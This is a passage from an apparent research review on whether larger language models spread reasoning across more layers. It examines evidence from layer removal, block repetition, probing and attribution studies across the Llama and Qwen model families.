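The tests measure different parts of the computation. The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it leaves out computation at the token where the model gives its answer. In the family stories, the last sentence is the first to identify the two people the question is about, so much of the reasoning may happen at the last token. An answer could become readable at layer 18 for an easy story and layer 22 for a hard one without any change in how much later tokens depend on those layers.

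Curth and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the choice of measure matters. They applied two measures from the earlier studies, the cosine and the relative length of each layer's contribution, to the same family stories. The results in pretrained models were mixed. Where the cosines differed, they tended to be closer to zero on *short* chains, which would mean that the easier stories involved more new features. So even when the number of steps is controlled, these measures don't show the pattern that the logit lens does.

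Some measures of depth may be too coarse to show whether a model uses more layers for harder questions. The 13B version of OLMo 2, for example, has an effective depth of 2.9% of its layers both after training and with random weights, according to the measure in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. A measure that barely distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one is unlikely to pick up differences in question difficulty. Hu and colleagues use different measures, but those also describe the overall geometry of the residual stream.

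Averaging over tokens could also hide an effect. The solution to a hard contest problem is mostly easy tokens, such as "the", "so" and digits copied from the line above. If one token in twenty needed ten extra layers, the average would rise by half a layer. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) instead proposes measuring the share of generated tokens whose predictions settle only in the last part of the model, which would make a few late tokens easier to detect.

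Differences in accuracy could also explain part of the result. The smaller models do badly on family stories of every length, so there is little difference between easy and hard stories to measure. Even in a larger model, a curve that climbs to 80% becomes visible sooner than one that climbs to 20%, although both may start at the same layer. But accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation, because the probability of family words also rises later for hard stories in the larger models, and it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. It would help to compare only stories that both the small and the large model solve. The depth-score results have a related gap, because Csordás and colleagues don't report how many of the MQuAKE and MATH questions the models could answer.

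The number of steps in a question may also differ from the number that the model takes. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) studied chained factual questions in Llama 3 and GPT-J, an older open model. The final answer often became readable at an earlier layer than the intermediate facts that should lead to it. A model might reach the answer by association, going straight from an author's name to a capital city without first identifying the country. A four-step question would then take no more layers than a two-step one. Results on GSM8K and AIME24 are even harder to interpret, since nobody knows how many steps each token of a solution requires.

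*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) adapts a pretrained model to each input by skipping some layers and repeating others. Early layers are used the most, but use becomes more even on harder problems, especially in 8B models, whose middle layers are used more consistently than those of smaller models. One would expect this pattern if larger models used more of their depth on hard questions, but it describes the layer sequences that the method selects, whereas the unmodified model always runs every layer once.

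### Models trained from scratch

Small models trained only on multi-step problems learn to use later layers for later steps. Csordás and colleagues trained transformers with 244 million parameters on arithmetic and applied residual erasure to four examples. Tokens from later steps stayed important until later layers, unlike in most examples from Llama 3.2 3B after fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

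They varied two things to find out why pretrained models don't behave this way. One was whether the model had to predict the question as well as the answer. The numbers in a random arithmetic question are unpredictable, so a model trained to predict them uses capacity to match a broad distribution of possibilities. Ordinary transformers that had to predict the questions made little use of the second half of their layers, much like large language models. Those trained only on the answers used significantly more of their layers.

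The architecture also affected how much of its depth a model used. In an ordinary transformer, a model that has learned to add in layer 5 can't add in layer 15 unless it learns addition again there. MoEUT, a mixture-of-experts transformer that Csordás and others designed in 2024, reuses the same layers repeatedly, so a skill learned once is available at every pass. MoEUT used more of its depth than the ordinary transformer even when it had to predict the questions.

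Using more layers didn't always help. On longer multiplication and division problems than those in training, the accuracies were:

| Training | Ordinary transformer | MoEUT |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts questions and answers | 41% | 36% |
| Predicts answers only | 48% | 63% |

MoEUT is well ahead when trained only on answers but, despite its deeper processing, slightly behind otherwise. This result is exploratory, and Csordás and colleagues present it that way. It rests on four examples inspected by eye, one of which every model got wrong.

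Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this more systematically in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained GPT-2-style models on invented facts about 500 people, linked by 20 relations such as "instructor", and on questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" In the model that learned four-hop questions, linear probes detected each intermediate person in a higher layer than the one before. The number of layers a model needed grew linearly with the number of hops. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound suggesting that this growth may be unavoidable for a model that looks facts up layer by layer. Linear growth is steeper than the logarithmic growth that Merrill and Sabharwal found sufficient for their graph problems, but those problems provide the links in the input, whereas this model has to recall each fact from its weights.

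The amount of training data needed grew much faster than the number of layers. About 20,000 questions were enough for two hops, but three hops took 200,000 and four hops 2 million. With 1 million four-hop questions, the model got only 6% right. The cause was the number of possible combinations of relations, since four-hop questions needed no extra data when the first two relations were always the same. Training on easier questions first reduced the data requirement but didn't remove it.

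Ordinary text probably contains few chains of four facts that leave the intermediate links unstated, and any one combination of relations must be rare. A pretrained model could therefore have plenty of layers for looking up facts step by step and still not have learned to use them that way. If so, adding layers would not make the model use more layers for harder questions unless the training data changed too.

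## Removing and repeating blocks of layers

When a researcher skips a single layer, the others can partly make up for it (self-repair), which makes that layer's contribution harder to measure. Researchers can avoid some of this problem by removing a whole block of consecutive layers, or running it twice, and recording how the effect on accuracy depends on the block's starting layer and length. A model with $L$ layers has $L(L+1)/2$ possible blocks, which is 666 for a 36-layer model, few enough to test them all. If the results change sharply at certain layers, those layers mark the boundaries of a region whose width researchers can compare between models.

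### How much of Llama 2 can go

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks from several older models, including the three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. To choose which $n$ layers to remove, they measured the angle between the vector that enters a block and the one that leaves it,

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

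and removed the block with the smallest average angle. If a block's output points almost the same way as its input, the next layer should notice little difference. These blocks were mostly in the deeper part of the model, just short of the last layer. Afterwards they "healed" the model with a small amount of training on web text.

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed roughly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. They place the drop at 45–55% of layers for the Llama 2 family, without a separate figure for each size, and at 40–50% where they discuss the 70B model alone:

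| Llama 2 model | Layers | Share removed at the drop | Layers removed at the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32 | 45–55% (family range) | 14–18 |
| 13B | 40 | 45–55% (family range) | 18–22 |
| 70B | 80 | 40–50% | 32–40 |

The 7B model has about 16 layers left just before the drop. If the 70B model also needed only 16 layers to answer these questions, it could lose 64 of its 80, but it fails after losing about half that many. The number of layers needed therefore seems to grow with the model's depth, as stretching predicts. But the drop might also come from connecting two layers that were not adjacent in training, since the mismatch between them grows as more layers are removed.

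Gromov and colleagues write that larger and deeper models tolerate layer removal better, but the range they give for the 70B model does not clearly show this. Model family matters more than size or depth. In the first-generation Qwen models, performance dropped when about 20% of the layers were removed.

After healing, the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, even past the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. The removed layers probably each made a small contribution, rather than none. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test may not reflect these losses, because the model's answer changes only when another option scores higher. On GSM8K, the 70B model got worse with any amount of removal.

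Lad and colleagues also compared model sizes, deleting single layers and swapping adjacent ones in GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and Pythia models with 24 or 32. Models with more layers were more robust. That would be expected from the layer counts alone, since one layer is 8% of the layers in the smallest GPT-2 and 2% in the largest. Both stretching and redundancy would produce this result.

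Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle did less harm than deleting one of them, so the order of neighbours matters little there. If deeper models take smaller steps, their neighbouring layers should be even easier to swap. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, and Lad and colleagues suggest two reasons other than depth. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and its layers have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less.

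### Layers that mathematics depends on

Models seem to tolerate missing layers less well on mathematics. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) disabled each layer of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in turn by setting its weights to zero. Disabling layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, severely damaged performance on GSM8K and MATH. They report falls of 60–80% from the baseline for the critical layers. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the largest falls were 10–30%.

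The critical layers were the same in the base models and in versions trained further by instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning, and they were the same for easy and hard problems. Qwen still wrote fluent text without layer 23.

Qwen's critical layer, layer 23, is at a relative depth of 0.82, while Llama's critical layers are at 0.47 and 0.56. Hu and colleagues' cosine rule puts the end of feature building at layer 20 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model on GSM8K. Layer 23 is therefore indispensable for solving the problem even though it is in the part of the model that supposedly only refines the prediction.

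One possible reason is the length of the answer. If disabling a layer caused an error in one token in a hundred, only 13% of 200-token solutions would be error-free, compared with nearly all two-token answers to trivia questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gromov and colleagues' 70B model was about as robust to layer removal on MMLU whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first.

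The measured effect of removing layers also depends on how the test is scored. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When the scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the earliest layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B seemed to matter. When the models had to generate an answer, removing middle or deep layers also lowered scores substantially. Knowledge tests in this literature mostly compare probabilities, while the maths tests require written solutions, so some of the reported difference between knowledge and reasoning may come from the scoring.

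Song and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell most when they removed layers such as 6, 23 or 35, dropping by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Layer 35 is the last, so it may matter more for producing output than for reasoning.

Neither study of mathematics compares sizes within a family. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models may spread retrieval more widely across their layers, because the original Llama 7B depended on some middle layers that Llama 3.1 8B could do without. But both models have 32 layers and nearly the same number of parameters, so the difference probably comes from training. It is still unknown whether a deeper Qwen2.5 model has one critical layer or several. Finding out would help test whether deeper models stretch the same computation over more layers, since in that case no single layer should matter so much.

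### Running a block twice

Repetition works the other way round. The experimenter leaves the weights alone and changes only the route: after the last layer of a chosen block, the vectors go back to the block's first layer and through it again before moving on. If $F(x)$ is what the block adds to its input $x$, the result of two passes is

$$x + F(x) + F(x + F(x))$$

which is roughly $x + 2F(x)$ if the block responds to its own output much as it did to the original input. Later layers receive a vector they were not trained on, so it is surprising that this ever helps.

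In 2024, David Noel Ng repeated a block of seven middle layers in a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers. The resulting model reached first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking (Ng, 2026, *LLM Neuroanatomy*). In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), Ng reports that repeating a single layer did nothing, repeating too many made the model worse, and only blocks of about seven worked. He infers that pretraining forms circuits that work only when they stay whole.

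That summary reports gains on every benchmark, but the model's description, *RYS XLarge*, lists a fall of 2.05% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The average gain was 2.61%, mostly from gains of 17.72% on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, and 8.16% on MATH. These results are somewhat credible because Ng chose the block using other questions.

The only sweep of repeated blocks across a wide range of Qwen3 sizes comes from John Broadway (2026), in *RYS on small language models*. The gains below are his, and the positions and shares follow from his layer numbers:

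| Qwen3 model | Layers | Best block | Relative depth at start | Share of depth | Maths | Reasoning | Blocks tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 28 | 10–12 (3 layers) | 0.36 | 11% | +6.3% | about 0 | not stated |
| 1.7B | 28 | 7–9 (3 layers) | 0.25 | 11% | +9.1% | −6% | 51 |
| 8B | 36 | 16–18 (3 layers) | 0.44 | 8% | +6.7% | +23.5% | 117 |
| 32B | 64 | 20–27 (8 layers) | 0.31 | 13% | +4.5% | +18% | 63 |

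(Broadway describes the 32B block as nine layers, but the model grows from 64 to 72.)

The block's length seems to fit what stretching predicts, since it grows from three layers to eight between the 28-layer and 64-layer models while staying near a tenth of the depth. Its starting point, however, varies between 0.25 and 0.44 of the depth with no trend, and already differs by three layers between the two 28-layer models. The growth in length also depends entirely on the 32B model, where Broadway tried 63 of 2,080 possible blocks. If that search was weighted towards longer blocks than the searches on the other models, that alone would tend to make the best block longer.

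### Whether the best blocks are more than luck

All of these results are self-published, and the tests are small. Broadway's reasoning figures of −6%, +23.5% and +18% match a loss of one question, a gain of four and a gain of three on a test of 17. If repeating a block changed just four of the 17 answers, each as likely to become right as wrong, one block in 16 would gain four questions by luck. That is about seven of the 117 blocks he tried on the 8B model. The true number would be lower because most blocks probably do real harm, but a search for the best of 117 will still pick out blocks that scored well by luck.

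The 8B result is also odd because, as Broadway notes, the unmodified model reasoned worse at this size than at any other, even 0.6B. A problem with the format of its answers seems more likely than a lack of ability. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) reproduced a system that chooses layers to skip or repeat for each question, and found that under the original setup its gain came entirely from repairing the format of the answers.

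Ng's later work makes it possible to see how much a search on few questions exaggerates. In Ng's *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), he scanned every block of Qwen3.5 27B, a newer model with 64 layers, using 16 maths questions and 16 questions about emotions in social situations. The winner was layers 24 to 34, with gains of 0.120 in maths and 0.090 on the emotional questions, a total of 0.210. He then retested 397 leading configurations on 120 maths questions and 139 emotional ones, and listed those that no smaller configuration could match:

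| Repeated layers | Share of depth | Maths | Emotional questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 2% | +0.018 | +0.095 | +0.112 |
| 31–33 | 5% | +0.021 | +0.097 | +0.118 |
| 30–34 | 8% | +0.028 | +0.098 | +0.126 |
| 26–33 | 13% | +0.028 | +0.101 | +0.129 |

The original winner isn't on the list, so its total on the larger tests can't have exceeded 0.129. Some of the fall may come from the different mix of questions, but selecting a block by luck produces this sort of fall. The small tests could also miss a good block. When Ng repeated single layers on the 16 emotional questions, no layer gained more than 0.013, yet layer 33 gained 0.095 on the larger set.

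A real effect remains after retesting, mostly on the emotional questions. The retest also undermines the idea that the circuit works only as a whole, because layer 33 alone provides 87% of the largest total gain.

Qwen3 8B is the best model for checking replication because separate groups have tested it. Westerhoff and colleagues tried every block on questions from six subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found the largest gain from layers 18–22. This is close to Broadway's 16–18, though the two blocks barely overlap. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) repeated nine layers of the same model, chosen by how well the looped model predicted separate reasoning text rather than by benchmark score. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K (p = 0.06) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on a 500-problem version of MATH (p = 0.74). There may be a small gain on GSM8K, but it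 is far smaller than 23.5%.

Plain repetition usually made models worse in the tests by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*. They had more success with a damped version, which for two passes takes half of the block's update each time:

$$x_1 = x + \tfrac{1}{2}F(x), \qquad x_2 = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}F(x_1)$$

The total change stays close to the $F(x)$ that later layers were trained to work with. This is almost stretching the model by hand, because it does the same work in twice as many steps of half the size. With four looped layers, the average gain was 0.22 percentage points for Qwen3 0.6B, 0.55 for 1.7B and 0.85 for 4B. Smaller steps alone therefore seem to help very little, although a model trained to take them might benefit more.

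Other searches have found useful blocks outside the middle. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) locates them in the first quarter of the layers and the last 15%. In its test of Qwen2.5 models on 250 questions, repeating blocks changed accuracy by +2.4 percentage points at 0.5B, +0.4 at 1.5B, +4.8 at 3B and −1.6 at 7B. Panuganti concludes that repetition helps small models and harms larger ones, but the 1.5B model's gain is one question and the 7B model's loss is four. The results don't worsen with depth either, as the 3B model has the most layers of the four and gained the most.

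No peer-reviewed study appears to have replicated the result for whole blocks in the middle. The peer-reviewed paper *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) duplicated only the attention parts, and the gains came from the initial layers. The preprint *From Growing to Looping* (2026) supports repeating middle blocks, but under different conditions. It divides a model into six blocks of four layers, trains the model further with one block looped, and finds that layers 8–11 and 12–15 are usually the best blocks to loop.

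Training with a loop also allows a fairer comparison between sizes. Sukthanker and Cameron trained Qwen3.5 models with and without a loop on the same data. The loop raised the 0.8B model's average on GSM8K and MATH from 44.2% to 48.3%, and the looped version scored higher in all four training runs. The same recipe produced no significant change at 4B or 9B. The 0.8B model has 24 layers and the others have 32, but it is also much narrower, so a shortage of layers may not be why only the smallest model improved. Scores can also rise without added depth. The 9B model has the same number of layers as the 4B model but scores 6 to 13 points higher on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

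### Why the best block is not the whole region

Even if we could reliably identify the best block to repeat, its size would not tell us how many layers the reasoning spans. Repetition helps when a block can take its own output as input and improve on it. If a layer performs one definite step, such as looking up the second fact in a chain, the model may need it only once and gain nothing from running it again.

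Removal and repetition pick out different layers because they measure different properties. In Qwen2.5 7B, Nepal and colleagues found that layer 23 was the critical one for mathematics, but when Panuganti repeated a block of three layers starting there, the maths score fell by 33.1%. The best block to repeat in his small test was layers 3 to 5, which Nepal and colleagues did not find critical.

The best block length is also a compromise. Each added layer may bring some benefit, but it pushes the result further from the inputs that later layers were trained on. In Qwen3 1.7B, Chen and colleagues found that the damped loop gained 0.55 points with four layers and lost 0.82 with six. This shows only that the damage starts to outweigh the benefit somewhere between four and six layers, not that the useful computation is four layers long. At other sizes they report comparing only three layers with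 four, which can't show whether the region grows with model size.

Ng compared how Qwen3.5 27B represents a fact and a poem, each in English and in Chinese. From about layer 10 to layer 50, the vectors depended more on the content than on the language, and he identifies this region with reasoning. It covers some 40 layers, while the blocks that passed his retest have between one and eight. Four short texts are weak evidence for the region's exact borders, and depending on content isn't the same as reasoning, but a region of this kind could easily be several times as wide as the best block to repeat.

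A full map of skipped and repeated blocks gives a better measure of breadth because it shows where behaviour changes. In Qwen3 8B, Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when they skipped or repeated any block that included layers from both sides of layer 6. Skipping layers beyond layer 25 was roughly harmless. The region between layers 6 and 25 takes up about 19 of the 36 layers, or 53%, although the best block to repeat has only about five.

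Making the same map for Qwen3 32B would directly test whether the stages stretch in proportion to the model's depth. If they do, the boundaries would move to about layers 11 and 44 of 64. If the model needs a fixed number of layers to process its input, as Wolfram and Schein suggested, the lower boundary would stay near layer 6. Ng puts the end of the corresponding early stage in his 64-layer model at about layer 5, which favours a fixed number. However, his model belongs to another generation of Qwen, and he used a different measure.

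## Evidence on whether layer organisation changes with scale

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) compares Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, with Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80. In the small model, information about how two objects are related is easiest to read in one group of layers. In the large model, it is easiest to read in two groups and harder to read in the layers between them. If the large model only spread the same computation over more layers, the pattern should have the same shape in both models.

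### From single objects to analogies

Bogdan fed the models very short texts and trained linear probes on each layer's activations. He treats the layers where a probe is most accurate as the ones that most strongly represent the property it predicts.

The simplest texts name one object, such as "An apple", and the probe predicts whether the object has some property, such as being edible. Across 300 objects and 20 properties, accuracy in the 3B model peaks in layers 2–7, falls, then rises again just before the output.

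He used three tests for relations between two things. In the first, a probe predicts how likely an object is to be found in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm. In the second, a probe predicts whether people consider two objects related, such as a church and an organ. In the third, the text names an animal and a food, and a probe predicts whether the animal would eat it. He trained this last probe on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse, so it couldn't succeed by memorising pairs such as deer and leaves. These relations are easiest to read in layers 8–12.

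The most complex texts are analogies, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". The harder false versions swap the last two items. Each pair still makes sense on its own, so the error is visible only when the two are compared. Accuracy peaks in layers 10–15, although Bogdan calls the difference from two-item relations subtle.

These results follow the usual pattern, with simple properties early and more abstract ones later. In the 70B model, however, all four relation and analogy tests he repeated gave two peaks, at layers 12–16 and 25–33. The peaks are clearest in what attention and the MLPs add to the residual stream. He found the same double peak in Qwen2.5 72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in DeepSeek V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters. A high parameter count is therefore not enough to produce it. The Qwen result also doesn't show that the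 double peak comes with scale, since he reports no test of a smaller Qwen model.

### Comparing the peaks by relative depth

The 70B model's peaks are at relative depths of 0.15–0.20 and 0.31–0.41. Stretching the small model's peaks to 80 layers shows which of the two is the unexpected one:

| Test | Peak in the 3B model | Relative depth | Same position in 80 layers | Peaks in the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
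| Two-item relations | 8–12 | 0.29–0.43 | 23–34 | 12–16 and 25–33 |
| Four-item analogies | 10–15 | 0.36–0.54 | 29–43 | 12–16 and 25–33 |

For relations, the later peak is almost exactly where stretching would put it. The earlier peak is new, and it is only a few layers deeper than the small model's peak in absolute terms. This could mean that one computation takes a roughly fixed number of layers and a later one stretches with the model. The fixed-length computation would fit Wolfram and Schein's suggestion that every model needs a similar number of layers to parse its input.

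Analogies fit the stretching account less well. Stretching should also widen the gap between relations and analogies, to about six to nine layers, but Bogdan gives the same two ranges for both. Because the ranges summarise several tests, a small gap might not show in them, but one of nine layers probably would.

The small model may also have too few layers to show two peaks clearly. If the large model's pattern were scaled down to 28 layers, it would have peaks at about layers 4–6 and 9–12, with a dip of only about three layers between them. Noise could easily hide such a dip in small data sets (the relatedness test has 60 word pairs). A model with 40 or 48 layers would be a better test, because the dip would be four or five layers long.

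The 70B model may retain the information through the dip at layers 17–24. The double peak is most evident in the layers' outputs, which are added to a running sum, the residual stream. Layers 17–24 may add other information without removing what layers 12–16 added.

Bogdan's explanation draws on another experiment, in which he put the short text before about 100 words of unrelated filler and probed the last word of the filler. In both models, the information from the short text was now easiest to read in deeper layers. In the 70B model, the attention outputs start to carry this information in the same layers where the dip occurs, and it is strongest in the residual stream around layer 35, close to the later peak. He suggests two possibilities, both of which he calls speculation. The large model may have two hierarchies, one that builds up the meaning of a phrase or sentence and another that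 uses that meaning to represent the wider context. Or the model may use the wider context to update its earlier representation of the phrase.

He also noticed that in roughly layers 40–70 of the large model, the accuracy from attention outputs zigzags from one layer to the next. He suggests that neighbouring layers coordinate what they represent. To measure the zigzag, he correlated each change in accuracy with the next and got an average of −0.33. The 3B model has a similar value, −0.41. But unrelated random scores would give about −0.5, because a layer that happens to score high produces a rise and then a fall.

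The better evidence is that the same layers tend to score high in different tests in the large model (an average correlation of 0.31 between the tests' zigzags) but not in the small one (0.06). This looks like a difference between the models, but it could arise without coordination, since some attention layers may write more readable information than their neighbours whatever the text.

### Readable information and used information

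A probe shows that information is present in a layer, not that the model uses it. This limitation matters more than usual here because a text like "A church and organ" contains no question, so there is no answer that could change if the information were removed.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use a method that separates the two. They run a model on two versions of a problem with different correct answers. After "The keys on the table", for example, the verb should be "are", and after "The key on the table" it should be "is". For each neuron $i$ in the MLPs, they calculate

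$$A_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\mathcal{L}$ is a score for how strongly the model prefers the original answer. The bracket measures whether the neuron responds to the difference between the versions. The derivative measures how much the model's preference would shift if the neuron's activation changed.

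Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for every plural subject and 1 for every singular one. A probe could use this neuron to tell plural subjects from singular ones perfectly. But if nothing downstream that affects the verb depends on the neuron, the derivative is zero, and so is $A_i$. Probe accuracy corresponds only to the part in brackets.

This method, called attribution patching, approximates activation patching with less compute. Either method could test the double peak. A researcher could ask the 70B model whether two objects are related, then replace the attention outputs with those from an unrelated pair, first in the early peak (layers 12–16), then in the dip (17–24), then in the later peak (25–33). If the answer changed for both peaks but not for the dip, the model would probably be using the relation at two separate stages. If it changed only for the later peak, the early one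 could be a by-product of processing the words. Without such a test, the double peak is evidence that the two models arrange their representations differently, but not that they arrange their computation differently.

The comparison also confounds size with training. Bogdan used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B because Meta released no other, while his 3B model appears to be the base version. I don't expect this difference to explain the double peak, so I consider it one of the weaker objections.

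Both peaks are in the first half of the model, and the texts contain no instructions. Wolfram and Schein found that Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version matched at all depths on ordinary text. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which the circuits behind a task largely remained after instruction tuning. Llama 3.1 70B is available with and without instruction tuning, so comparing the two versions would be easy.

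### Layer boundaries in eight models

Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where processing changes from one kind to another. They combined three signals for each pair of neighbouring layers: how differently the two layers represent the same inputs (measured by CKA), and how much the accuracy of seven linguistic probes and the attention patterns change between them. They took the two most prominent peaks in the combined curve as the boundaries between local, intermediate and global processing.

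The boundaries vary a great deal between models. In Llama 2 7B they are at 31% and 72% of the depth, and in Qwen1.5 14B at 5% and 22.5%. The four pairs of models from the same generation allow a comparison by size:

| Models | Layers | Boundaries in the smaller | Boundaries in the larger | Stretching predicts | 95% intervals in the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 32, 40 | 10, 23 | 15, 28 | 13, 29 | 3–29, 11–37 |
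| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 32, 80 | 13, 26 | 28, 55 | 33, 65 | 3–62, 16–76 |
| Qwen1.5 7B and 14B | 32, 40 | 2, 12 | 2, 9 | 3, 15 | 2–2, 6–8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | 28, 48 | 7, 24 | 4, 28 | 12, 41 | 3–36, 12–45 |

In the Llama pairs, the boundaries are roughly where stretching would put them. In Qwen2.5, the last region grows from 4 layers to 20, or from 14% of the model to 42%, which would be a large change in organisation. But Hu and colleagues' cosine rule places the transition at a similar relative depth in the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models (0.75 and 0.69).

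The intervals in the last column, which come from resampling the data 1,000 times, cast doubt on all of these differences. For Llama 3 70B, the lower boundary could be anywhere from 4% to 78% of the depth. The lower of two randomly chosen layers would fall between 1% and 84% of the depth 95% of the time, which is only a slightly wider range. Only Qwen1.5 14B has narrow intervals, but its reported second boundary, layer 9, is outside the interval for that boundary, which is layers 6–8.

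Zhang, Dong and Xu say that wide intervals for a boundary's position reflect gradual transitions rather than a failure of the method. That may be true, but gradual transitions fit poorly with their claim that the boundaries are discrete. And if a boundary could be almost anywhere, we can't tell whether its position changes in a larger model.

The three signals also often give different boundaries. For the second boundary in Llama 3 70B, CKA gives layer 77, the probes give 55 and attention gives 28. For the first boundary, the separate signals give layers 3, 3 and 4, yet the combined curve gives layer 28. CKA alone places the first boundary between layers 2 and 6 in all eight models, which range from 28 to 80 layers. This looks more like an early stage of fixed length than one that grows with model depth, though CKA may only be picking up the unusual behaviour of the first few layers.

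Zhang, Dong and Xu argue that model family determines the boundaries and size hardly matters. The boundaries fall at fairly similar relative depths in the four Llama models, but not in the Qwen models. However, their evidence against an effect of size is a correlation of 0.17 (p = 0.69) across eight models from two families. They calculate that a sample this small has only a 27% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and that a good chance would require 28 models. They also note that in Qwen1.5 a change of size alone seems enough to move the second boundary.

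In their one experiment that changed the models' activations, they added random noise to all the layers of one region at a time and measured the effect on generated text. Per layer, noise did the most damage in the first region of Llama 3 8B but in the last region of Llama 3 70B. This could be a real difference between the two sizes, although noise of a fixed strength disturbs a model more where its activation vectors are shorter. The experiment doesn't support the detected region boundaries. In three of the eight models, noise had a larger average effect in randomly chosen regions than in the detected ones, and 20 random trials per model were too few to settle which kind of region is more sensitive.

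### A comparison of last layers

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) makes the boldest claim about scale, but its results can't show how a model divides work among its layers, because Anderson recorded only the last layer. The paper compares the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, which has about nine times as many parameters, and claims that larger models restructure their reasoning differently in different subjects. The "trajectories" it describes run from one generated token to the next, not from one layer to the next.

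They might still show that the outcome of that work changes. Anderson's main measure is the number of principal components (independent directions) needed to capture 95% of the variance in a set of vectors:

| Subject | Problems | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 | 274 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 | 501 |
| Science | 500 | 237 | 235 |

In code, the number falls by about 20%. Anderson calls the change in law "crystallisation" and says that scale does not affect mathematics or science.

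The number 501 appears three times, for two subjects and two models, which is suspicious. The analysis may have calculated only 500 components and returned 501 whenever they fell short of 95%. In that case the drop in law would be real, and perhaps larger than reported, but the result for mathematics would be meaningless, since the true numbers could be as different as 600 and 2,000. The low figures for code are also weak evidence about programming, because the code test has only 164 problems, which can't vary in more than 163 directions.

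These vectors may also reflect how each model opens its response. They come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, and the model turns them directly into the first token of its response. If the 70B model opens its legal analyses more uniformly than the 8B model, its vectors would vary less for that reason alone.

Other measures do use the generated text. In law, the direction from the first vector to the last became more similar across problems, with the average cosine rising from 0.72 to 0.94. This suggests that the 70B model's responses end in more similar states, but a required answer format could contribute to that, and the measure still covers only one layer.

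### Neurons for different kinds of reasoning in two Qwen2.5 models

Han and colleagues provide some evidence of stability, based on how neurons affect answers. They studied six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores, then measured how many of these neurons pairs of tasks shared. They also tested whether accuracy on each task fell when they replaced the activations of another task's neurons with misleading ones.

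They don't compare sizes within a family, but their results for individual models include two from Qwen2.5:

| Measure | Qwen2.5 32B (64 layers) | Qwen2.5 72B (80 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons shared by tasks in the same domain | 12.4% | 14.2% |
| Neurons shared by tasks in different domains | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Accuracy lost, neurons from the same domain | 24.0 points | 25.8 points |
| Accuracy lost, neurons from another domain | 2.1 points | 2.3 points |

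The two models separate the domains to almost the same degree, so the 72B model's neurons are no more specialised by this measure, even though the model is deeper and wider. The pattern of which tasks share neurons is also similar across all six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between models.

This is a different kind of organisation from the one in Bogdan's probes, because two models could keep arithmetic and social reasoning equally separate while placing them at different depths. Han and colleagues report the neurons' relative depth only as an average over all six models, so we can't tell from it whether Qwen2.5 72B differs from Qwen2.5 32B. In that average, the important neurons for every domain are concentrated in the middle-to-late layers, and language also has a substantial share in the early layers.

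The method also favours later layers, because Han and colleagues calculate the scores only at the last token before the answer, which leaves out work that early layers do on earlier tokens. They score MLP neurons and not attention heads, so they would miss much of a change like the double peak, which Bogdan examined mainly in attention outputs.

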